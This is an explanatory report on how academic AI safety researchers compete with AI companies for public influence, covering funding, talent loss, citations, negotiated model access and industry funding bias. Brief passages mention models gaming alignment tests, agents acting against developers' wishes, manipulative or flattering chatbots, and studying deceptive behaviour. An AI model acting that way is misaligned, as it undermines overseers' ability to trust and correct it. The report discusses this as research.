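# Can academic AI safety researchers compete with technology companies for public attention and influence?

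## The competitors and what they are competing for

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control, and how to prevent that harm. Universities, companies, nonprofits and governments all do this work. Academic AI safety researchers are those whose main employer is a university. Many of them want the public to take the risks seriously and lawmakers to act on them. They compete for this influence with AI companies, the firms that develop or sell advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies also talk about the risks, often at the same hearings and in the same news stories, and they could gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the public and lawmakers conclude.

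Most of this rivalry is recent. Academics were publishing on the dangers of AI well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but few people outside the field had much reason to care. AI has since become the subject of bills, ballot measures and campaign spending.

### Who is competing

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, is among the best-known university groups. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016, and it has had branches at Michigan and Cornell. CHAI (2020) counted 9 faculty investigators and 18 affiliate faculty in a report on its first four years. The University of Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former Berkeley student, leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. Groups like these are small, and many of their members are students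 who will leave within a few years. Of the four CHAI students who finished doctorates in the year to April 2023, one went to DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, and another to FAR.AI, a safety research organization, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023).

A good deal of AI safety work is done by organizations that are neither universities nor technology companies. Some safety nonprofits, such as the Center for AI Safety, combine research with public campaigning. Others train people, including GovAI, which began at Oxford and lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) among the places its alumni went in 2025. Philanthropic funders pay for research inside and outside universities. CHAI began with a gift of $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Outside evaluators,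 such as the nonprofit METR and the government body AISI, test companies' models without selling any of their own. AISI drew on universities from the start, and its *First Progress Report* announced that it had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge within 11 weeks.

Companies also employ safety researchers, who may know the newest models better than any academic can. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the major US universities it compared them with.

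Individuals are often hard to classify. A paid job, shared post, consultancy or ownership stake in a company counts as an industry affiliation, and some university researchers have or used to have one. CHAI's *Our People* lists a Berkeley professor who worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, and a part-time research scientist who spends most of his time running an AI company. It also lists Russell's executive assistant, whose duties include public relations and who works for a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. So when a newspaper quotes Russell, a nonprofit may have helped arrange it, and calling any resulting influence "academic" is slightly imprecise.

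The companies are also divided. According to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network backs candidates who favor binding safety rules, while OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to a rival network that wants one federal law to override state laws. An academic who argues for regulation may find a company on the same side, with far more money to spend.

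### The difference in resources

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). That is nearly twice the $8.75 billion that Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main public funder of university research in the United States, for all the fields it supports in the whole of fiscal 2026.

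The gap is wider for AI research alone. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) puts the agency's planned AI spending for fiscal 2025 at $965 million. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earned that in a little over five days. The median NSF research grant in fiscal 2025 was $154,200 a year. The $965 million overstates the funding for academic safety research, because it covers education, computing infrastructure and applied research as well as any safety work, and only about 80% of NSF's money goes to colleges and universities, as Widder (2026) points out in *IMHO*.

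Other companies operate on a similar scale. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $40 billion, compared with $47 billion for Anthropic in May, but warned that the two companies may calculate it differently. Anthropic's run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

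Public research funding may shrink. The administration has requested $655 million for AI at NSF in fiscal 2027, about a third less than in 2025. Under its budget request, the agency expects to fund 7% of research grant proposals, down from 18%, and would close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. Congress may provide more than the administration requests, as it did for fiscal 2026, when the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the agency and Congress provided more than twice that. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers in July 2026 that overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. The $5 billion in the title is for using AI in science, not for studying its dangers.

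Revenue is a crude measure of power over public debate because companies spend most of it on other things, above all computing. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Only a small fraction of revenue goes to press offices, lobbying and campaigns, but that fraction can still exceed academic funding. Anthropic gave $40 million to a single political nonprofit, about seven times the grant that launched CHAI and was meant to last five years.

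### From attention to influence

Attention is how often people see, quote or search for a person or message. Influence is a change in opinion, law or company conduct that would not have happened without that person or message. Appearing on television every week does not guarantee a professor any influence, and a scientist unknown to voters can change a law by giving a committee's staff one good definition.

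Researchers who work through the public need several things to happen before attention becomes influence. People must see the researcher, believe what they hear, change their opinion and care enough about the subject to vote or act on it. Then a legislature or a company must respond. A campaign that succeeds at one of these steps can still fail at the next.

News mentions are the usual measure of visibility. Russell's 2023 report describes "hundreds" of invited talks and media appearances in a year and lists 37 selected media items. Five of these predate ChatGPT's release. Twenty-three date from 30 March 2023 or later, in the two months after Russell and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Such a count shows that reporters wanted an expert, but not whether readers remembered the expert or whether the quotation was central to the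 story or added at the end for balance.

Trust polls measure whether people would believe what they hear, usually from broad groups such as scientists or technology executives. They therefore don't measure how much people still trust a particular professor who says something unwelcome or turns out to have taken a company's money. People can also trust someone highly without adopting that person's views.

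A survey experiment comes closer to measuring a change of opinion. The researcher randomly assigns people to read one message, another message or none, then asks everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. But participants read the message because someone asked them to, they seldom hear the other side reply, and the effect may be gone in a week. Commercial message tests do something similar with less rigor. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, found that people supported six policy measures, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. If that holds up, a researcher who spends years persuading people that AI could be catastrophic may not be increasing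 support for these measures.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, regardless of which side they take. Polls on voting priorities measure it. Legislators can easily ignore a large majority if the issue has low salience. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices, in which mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute is an advocacy group, but other pollsters find much the same. The Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and notes that federal policy had still cleared barriers for industry.

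The stakes appear to have risen. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, which Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Exit polls record the reasons voters give, which may not be their actual reasons. This question also combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about a nearby data center may have no view on whether AI could escape human control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) treats the overlap between everyday concerns and AI as an opportunity, arguing that campaigns about harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health can draw attention to AI in general and so create demand for structural rules.

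A change in the law should be checked against the text of the bill. Russell's report claims that his involvement was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems, the software that chooses what social media users see, onto the high-risk list of the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament did put the largest platforms' recommender systems on that list in its 2023 draft, but the law that the EU adopted in 2024 left them off. Bill text can therefore show a success that is later reversed, and even the final wording doesn't show whether the law is enforced. Bill text also doesn't show the bills that never appeared because someone talked a legislator out of them, or the changes that companies make without any law.

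### The attribution problem

If concern about AI rises by ten points in the year after a group of professors begins a campaign to raise it, the campaign may have had nothing to do with the increase. In the same year, a company may have disclosed a serious accident, its own staff may have given alarming interviews, a nonprofit may have bought advertisements, and electricity bills may have gone up near a data center.

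Some of the rival influences on public opinion about AI are older than the field of AI safety. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that a notable share of people's open-ended answers about AI invoked *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She could not recall a feature film that had portrayed smartphones as sinister. Anyone who now warns the public about dangerous machines is addressing an audience already familiar with the idea from films.

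Detailed records don't make influence easy to measure either, and academics leave far fewer of them than political campaigns do. Campaign spending is recorded to the dollar, and Gage reports that two groups hostile to AI-industry money saw all 11 candidates they targeted lose in November 2026. But Gage warns against reading much into this result, since most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

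Three kinds of evidence would help academics show that they have influence. Experiments can separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message by giving everyone the same warning, attributing it at random to a university professor, a company's safety researcher or a nonprofit, and comparing the answers. Timing helps when opinion moves soon after a researcher's statement, in a week with no competing event, and doesn't move in places where the statement got no coverage. For laws, the most useful evidence is traceable wording. If a phrase or numerical threshold first appears in an academic's paper or testimony, is absent from earlier drafts of the bill and then appears in a later one, it is hard to attribute to anyone else, unless a nonprofit had been circulating the same phrase.

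Jonathan Stray of CHAI co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether platforms should be liable for what their algorithms recommend. Russell's report notes that the oral arguments cited the brief. The Court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding the question, although the report says the Court agreed with the brief's position. The citation shows that the brief got attention from people who mattered, but not that it influenced the outcome. Any credit would also have to be shared, because the brief was a joint effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, and others.

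### Is the contest winnable?

The pessimistic case is that technology companies have more money than academic researchers and can reach people directly through products they use every day. Companies can also announce findings when it suits them and have press offices to publicize them. Reporters and lawmakers need these companies because they have the newest models. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and political influence. McCoy thinks AI safety needs allies with members and votes, such as groups of people worried about jobs, surveillance or their children, because the organized groups that take part will shape what Congress passes.

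The more hopeful case is that companies cannot easily buy what academics have. The commentator Anton Leicht, in the same article, names expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation as the safety community's strongest assets. Credibility gives academics access to policymakers. Between January and May 2023, Russell had meetings at 10 Downing Street, the British Foreign Office and the US State Department, and with the staff of three senators. Public opinion can also outweigh money. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the data center industry in November 2026.

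McCoy and Leicht largely agree about the money but disagree about what happens to credibility when experts join a popular movement. Leicht fears that a clumsy movement would spoil both assets, and that extinction risk would be dropped once the movement took on everyone else's complaints. McCoy's side can answer that extinction risk is already a low priority for the public, since a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, cited by Transformer, found that existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group.

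Academics and their allies may also not have tried very hard to compete. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that US AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and blames a culture that gives more status to research. It also reports that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover". The ratio is one writer's estimate, made while arguing for more advocacy. But if it is roughly right, some of what looks like defeat by richer opponents is a failure to take part, which would be much easier to fix.

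## Doing research that counts without a company's resources

Academic groups working alone developed about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but less than 10% in the 2020s, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学*, 2026). University researchers who want to study the most capable systems now have to study ones that companies built and can withhold.

An academic group that wants the public or lawmakers to listen needs new findings. Getting them usually takes computing power, access to current models, skilled staff and enough speed to publish before the models change, all of which are in short supply at universities.

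### Computing power

Until about 2012, AI researchers at universities and companies mostly used the same general-purpose hardware and competed on ideas. That year, three researchers from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics processors, chips originally meant for video games. Google bought their start-up the following year. The new approach, deep learning, gave an advantage to whoever could afford the most hardware, and the computing power behind leading AI projects began to double every 3.4 months instead of every two years.

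*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) describes a "compute divide" in AI research. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and used the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference per year than estimated. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The papers' vocabulary suggested that access to computing explained part of the difference.

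In 2020, the divide separated rich universities from poorer ones, as well as companies from universities. Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge, which host some of the best-known safety groups, were among the rich ones, and companies seeking academic partners mostly chose universities like them.

Even those universities have since fallen behind at the frontier. Companies working alone built about 81% of the most advanced models by 2022, according to 爱范儿. *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future* puts the AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025, nearly 400 times what the National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI that year. The expected figure for the four companies in 2026 was $650 billion. Plenty of safety research costs far less than training a frontier model, but some needs frontier equipment. When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined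 Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research at the frontier requires.

### What citations measure

Citations are the usual way to compare research groups, and by that measure the companies are well ahead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 study covering January 2020 to March 2025, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above every university it tracked. The researchers searched an open database for papers with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract and an author at one of five companies or six American universities. They added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, which the database largely misses. They used an AI model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 of the 9,439 as safety or reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. They split credit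 for joint papers by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

When the researchers counted safety papers instead of citations, most of the companies' lead disappeared, although Google DeepMind still published more than any university. The companies publish fewer papers, but theirs are cited much more often. Across all generative AI research, OpenAI averaged 278 citations a paper and Anthropic 131, compared with 24 for Stanford and 23 for Berkeley.

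A few papers can produce averages like these. The dataset omits an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's citation total for generative AI research by nearly three-quarters. The comparison also leaves out every university outside the United States, including Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal.

Färber and Tampakis (2023) found the same pattern in an older and broader analysis, *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*. They compared about 72,000 university papers, 1,500 company papers and 3,800 joint papers published since 2012. Company papers averaged 83.6 citations, and university papers averaged 17.2. The company average fell to 41.3 without Google and to 24.3 without the three most productive companies, which was still above the university average.

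They also compared attention scores from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research in news stories, blogs, social media and policy documents. The average score was 28.6 for company papers and 12 for university papers. But the median was 3 for both, so a typical company paper got about as little attention as a typical university paper, and a few widely noticed papers raised the company average. Only 294 company papers had a score, which makes that average rather unreliable.

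Färber and Tampakis don't conclude that companies do better research, since citations measure usefulness to other scientists better than they measure originality or soundness. They also ran the same comparison on electrical engineering and found that company and university papers had similar citation counts, so a company's name evidently doesn't attract citations in every field.

Access is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Google's 2018 paper on BERT, a language model that other researchers could build on, had more than 15,000 citations in the dataset. Researchers who use BERT cite the paper whether or not they think it was good science. A university group that cannot afford to build such a model cannot get those citations, however good its ideas are. Fame probably helps too, especially for the few papers that the press covers, but none of these studies separates its effect from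 that of access.

In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023) tried to follow ideas instead of papers. They looked for phrases that tend to appear in a paper's abstract when it cites an earlier paper that used them, but seldom otherwise. Large technology companies, universities and collaborations between the two shared credit about equally for the phrases that fit this pattern best. The most cited papers were the collaborations. This may be because company hardware and academic expertise work well together, or only because companies choose the strongest academics as partners.

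Citations are a poor guide to public influence. Färber and Tampakis found only a weak correlation between a paper's citations and the attention it gets online.

### The pull of company jobs

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to confidential US Census employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay is an obvious reason. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings for the top 1% of researchers rose from $595,000 to about $1.94 million in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars.

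The rate of departure is lower than these salaries might suggest. In the early 2020s, about 3.4% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year, up from 2.2%. Among those under 40, the figure reached 6.6% in 2021. But departures add up, because about 70% of those who leave are still in industry five years later. Three years after moving, researchers who went to industry published about 65% fewer papers and obtained several times as many patents as those who moved to another university.

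In this data, "industry" means any employer outside higher education, so a professor who left Berkeley for the nonprofit METR would count as having joined industry. The records end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

Evidence since then is mostly counts and names of professors who have gone to AI companies. The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarizes a report by The Information that in July 2026 alone, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta and Maissam Barkeshli left for Anthropic. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that departures had risen sharply during the year. He expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it is hard to give up the companies' resources and return to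 working with graduate students who have very little equipment.

Some companies hire academics directly into safety and policy work. Minutes after winning mathematics' most prestigious award, Toronto professor Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). Google and Anthropic also hired three prominent economics professors within a few months to study AI's effects on jobs. The companies gain experts whom lawmakers already regard as independent.

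A researcher may do more for safety inside a company than outside, and several have presumably moved for that reason. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who stayed in academia, fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. In Lawfare, they describe friends and colleagues leaving for what they call the "Silicon Tower" (Frazier, 2026, *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*). Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the founders of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open appeal to company researchers, some of them his former students.

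### University careers and speed

Universities also make public work unattractive to many of the people who remain. An assistant professor typically has six or seven years to earn tenure, and the decision depends mostly on publications, grants and the opinions of senior scholars in the same discipline. A month spent explaining AI evaluations to a committee's staff adds little to any of these. A doctoral student has even less time. Safety research that combines computer science with law or policy can also be hard to place in a department, because each department may regard half of it as outside its field. On the podcast Scaling Laws, Frazier, Hurwitz and Chilson (2025) discussed how academics interested in AI governance might overcome these incentives and disciplinary divisions.

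Most evidence about how much public work harms academics' careers comes from their own accounts, so the harm is hard to estimate. It must vary a lot. A tenured professor can testify against a company with little risk to their job, and a well-known one may attract students and funders by doing so. But the students and postdoctoral researchers who run most of the experiments don't have that protection.

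Publishing success can lead researchers to leave academia for companies sooner. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. For female students and postdocs, it also raised the chance of a tenure-track job. Miserocchi et al. estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. University groups that train their students well are therefore also training some of the companies' future recruits.

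Peer review delays publication. Färber and Tampakis worked from a database released in July 2021, submitted their article in November 2022 and had it accepted in October 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT three weeks after they submitted. Most AI researchers avoid this wait by posting drafts online, but tenure committees give drafts less weight than published articles.

Companies may also be doing research faster. Chandar and Frazier cite an OpenAI estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by the company's median researcher, with models months ahead of anything the public can use. This is OpenAI's estimate of its own productivity, and it measures days of work rather than discoveries. Academics can also use agents, though older ones and on smaller budgets. But a group that plans a two-year study of a particular model will probably publish after the company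 has replaced it.

Academics can respond to these disadvantages by studying harms that companies neglect, testing released models from outside, negotiating access to unreleased ones, or pressing for public computing. Many groups will do more than one of these.

### Studying neglected harms

Companies have little reason to publicize problems that could reduce sales or invite lawsuits. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to eight kinds of risk that arise once people are using a system. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. The numbers below cover January 2020 to March 2025 and are adjusted for shared authorship.

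| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Financial uses | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and other behavioral risks | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper overall. Compared with that ratio, companies look especially absent from research on medicine and misinformation. The ratio for persuasion and flattery is close to the overall one, which means that universities neglected these subjects almost as much as companies did. None of the behavioral papers dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A small university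 group could have been among the first to study addiction or these relationships, without training its own model.

The keyword search will have missed papers that used other words, and the gaps may have narrowed since March 2025. Safety researchers may also object that these are the wrong harms to study. The study attributes part of the neglect to a preoccupation with existential risk, which it describes as entering universities through centers including Berkeley's CHAI. Researchers who think AI could escape human control will not be satisfied with studying hiring software. They may more readily accept research on persuasion and flattery, since a system that manipulates its users would also be harder to supervise.

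The practical difficulty is getting data on how people use AI products. Companies hold those records, while outsiders rely on incidents reported in the press and chat logs that happen to become public. A researcher can document a disturbing case in detail without knowing whether it happened to ten people or ten thousand, so the company can call it a rare exception and the researcher can't check.

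The study proposes tiered access to these records. Approved academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. A legal safe harbor would protect the companies that share data and the researchers who examine it. Companies are unlikely to volunteer, because the logs could be used against them in court.

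### Testing released models from outside

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and the company doesn't have to approve the results. Other researchers can repeat the test, at least while the model remains available. Outside testing is therefore the most independent option, and usually the cheapest.

Testing a company's model from outside works best for showing that it can do something harmful, since one well-documented example is enough. Showing that a model is safe is much harder. Researchers who use a company's programming interface often can't see the internal workings that matter most for safety. The interface may also lack safeguards that the company builds into its own app, so a failure found in one may not occur in the other. Once researchers publish their test questions, the next model will probably encounter them in training, so a better score may reflect familiarity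 instead of better behavior. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar problem with companies' own tests of whether models share human aims, where it is hard to tell whether training improved the models or taught them to game the tests.

Anyone can download the internal numbers of an open-weight model, so academics can examine and change them. Universities can also build modest models of their own. A Stanford doctoral student whom Koyejo advised developed a well-regarded model, Marin 32B, before Koyejo left for Meta. It is unclear whether findings from such a model hold for larger ones.

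Academic research probably fails most often by coming too late. A group reports a serious flaw, the company replies that its current model no longer has it, and the group needs months to check. Reporters and lawmakers may have moved on by then. Outside researchers also can't test models that a company is using internally before release or never releases.

### Negotiating access

Outsiders need a company's permission to study its unreleased models. In the most detailed recent example, the nonprofit METR spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on model performance, computing and staffing. It took no payment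 but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Different analyses of the benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave an estimate of 1.4 times.

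METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

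Readers can therefore argue about the benchmark analysis, but they cannot examine much of what persuaded METR and have to trust its judgment. That may be reasonable given METR's record, but it is a weaker basis than science normally aims for. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that outsiders cannot inspect, partly because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

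Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If AI is accelerating AI research, publishing how could help Anthropic's competitors speed up too, which a safety researcher might also want to avoid. But the same reason would justify withholding almost anything commercially valuable, and the company decides what to withhold.

Negotiated access has not kept METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies don't always require heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta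 and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, with exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic seems to have guarded its research methods more closely than evidence of how its agents might misbehave.

METR published the November assessment a week after its team finished at Anthropic, and the Associated Press covered it the same day in a story that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Few university groups could match that pace, and any influence that follows belongs to a nonprofit. Universities seem to have little part in such arrangements so far. Anthropic named no university in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced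 "employee-like access" for METR, listed the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators, and described early discussions with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

An academic group would face difficulties that METR does not. A doctoral student needs a thesis that others can read, and a company with the right to redact could remove its central chapter. Universities also tend to lack the staff and security arrangements for months of work inside a company. Professors could instead join an evaluator's team for a few months, but the evaluator would negotiate the terms.

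A university that does negotiate should secure at least the right METR had, to say that something is missing and how much the findings depend on it. Otherwise, readers could mistake a heavily edited report for a complete one. Researchers should also worry about access that a company can withdraw after an unfavorable report, since a group whose next three papers depend on the company's goodwill may soften its wording without being asked.

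### Building public computing

In 2020, Ahmed and Wahed proposed a different remedy, a "national research cloud" through which the government would give academics computing power. The National Science Foundation began a pilot version, the National AI Research Resource, in January 2024. Universities outside the top 50 would benefit most from shared machines, and no company could cut off a researcher who published something unwelcome. Researchers could also use the machines for experiments that outsiders cannot run on a company's product, such as training the same open model in several ways to see which produces deceptive behavior.

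Public computing will not match the companies' scale. Four companies expected to spend more than $600 billion in 2026, and researchers in every scientific field would have to share a $1 billion public cloud. The administration has proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's AI budget, which includes computing infrastructure. The government can also decide which research gets time on the computers it pays for.

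More hardware would not give safety researchers access to unreleased models or usage records. The cloud would also need people who know how to use it. If young researchers continue to leave at the rate Akcigit and colleagues measured for 2021, a university would lose about half of any group of them within ten years, before counting any who later return.

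## Accepting money without losing independence

A university group that cannot afford computing power, staff or access to models has to get them from someone else, usually a company, a foundation or a government. Funders can get research they like from honest scientists by choosing whom to pay and what data to share, so they seldom need to ask for a false result. Even if the money did not affect the findings, people may stop believing the research once they learn who paid for it.

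### How money changes honest research

Most evidence about funders' influence comes from older industries. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) applies the lessons of tobacco, soda and medicine to technology companies, mainly social media platforms. Its cases are fairly relevant to AI, because outsiders need data from AI companies to study their products, just as they do from social media platforms.

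A funder can influence which questions scientists ask. Coca-Cola paid for extensive research on inactivity as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Such findings can be correct and still draw attention away from the funder's product. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of labels that discourage users from sharing misinformation. Such labels treat misinformation as a problem of user behavior rather than platform design. An AI company could similarly fund research on how people misuse chatbots but not on how chatbots encourage dependence.

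Funders can also influence a field by choosing whom to support. A company can look for researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes, pay them and leave them alone. The money helps them publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this happened in heart medicine, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Because nobody has to change their mind, a funder may have influenced the field even when a professor can truthfully say it never interfered.

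Control of data gives companies more direct power. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing program with Facebook's owner, Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had published several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta did this deliberately, but outsiders had no other records to check the data against. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and the researchers' papers did not mention them when they came out.

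Even the choice of statistical test can favor a company. In one study, Meta's researchers accepted a result as evidence that Facebook improved well-being if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time. The election project, which used a much stricter test, found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The probability of that result arising by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction is good practice, so they may well have been right, but it looks bad to apply a looser standard to good news about the company.

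Self-censorship is the hardest influence to document because there is no record of a paper that nobody wrote. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all their existing data or pay $42,000 a month, and others who rely on a company's data may have decided not to antagonize that company. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) gives an older example from the University of Toronto, where Imperial Tobacco stopped supporting the law faculty's annual conference after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A dean who has lost a sponsor this way may discourage the next group of students without hearing from the company.

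Readers could allow for these influences if they knew about the money, but often they don't. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its funding or fellowships, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. The comparison is rough because it compares people with papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found more telling evidence in papers that acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests, apparently because the researchers saw no conflict.

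In medicine, reviewers have found that industry-funded studies report better results for the funder's product than other studies do. Someone could test for the same pattern in AI safety by collecting studies of the same question about the same model and checking whether the answers differ by who paid. Until someone does, we can only guess how large the effect is in AI, though the mechanisms behind it are plausible there.

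### Counting company ties

The best-known count of company ties among AI researchers is the 2020 Grey Hoodie study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla. It covered 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The Abdallas used each professor's website and CV to find out whether any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had ever funded the professor's research, paid for part of their graduate training or employed them. A single internship counted as a tie.

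| Professors | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Share with a tie, unknowns excluded | Share with a tie, everyone included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

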